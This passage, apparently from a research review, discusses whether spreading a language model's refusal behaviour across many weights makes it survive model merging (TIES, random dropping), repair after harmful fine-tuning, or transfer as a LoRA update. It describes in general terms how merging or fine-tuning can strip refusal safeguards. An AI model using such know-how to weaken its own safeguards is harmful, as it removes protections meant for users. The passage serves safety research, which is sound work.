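Spreading refusal out could make it harder or easier to merge, depending on the merging method. TIES discards the smallest changes, so it might delete much of a refusal update made up of many small changes. Methods that drop changes at random could do less harm to a model that learned to refuse with random activations switched off, although dropping weight changes is not the same as dropping activations.

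The effect on repair is just as uncertain. Zhang, He and colleagues restored refusal with a single example, perhaps because fine-tuning had broken one link between recognizing harm and refusing. A model with several such links might need more examples to restore them all, or restoring one might be enough. Transferring spread-out refusal to another model looks at least possible, since Coalson and Hong got similar results when they trained their method as a LoRA update with about 5% as many parameters as the model, but they did not add that update to a different fine-tuned model. None of the studies described here measured both how well spread-out refusal resists removal and how easily developers can repair or transfer it, so it is unknown whether there is a trade-off.
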